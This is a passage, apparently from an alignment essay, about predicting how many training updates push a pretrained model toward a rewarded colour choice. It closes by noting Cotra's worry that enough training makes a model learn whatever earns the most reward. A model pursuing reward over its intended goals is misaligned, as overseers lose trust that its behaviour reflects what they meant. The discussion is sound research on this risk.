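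To make such a prediction, researchers would measure how often the pretrained model approaches each colour and how much reward each choice earns, then calculate how many updates the model would need to favour red. A correct prediction would be good evidence for step count as a measure, but it might not reassure Cotra much, because the same calculation implies that with enough further training the model will learn whatever earns the most reward.
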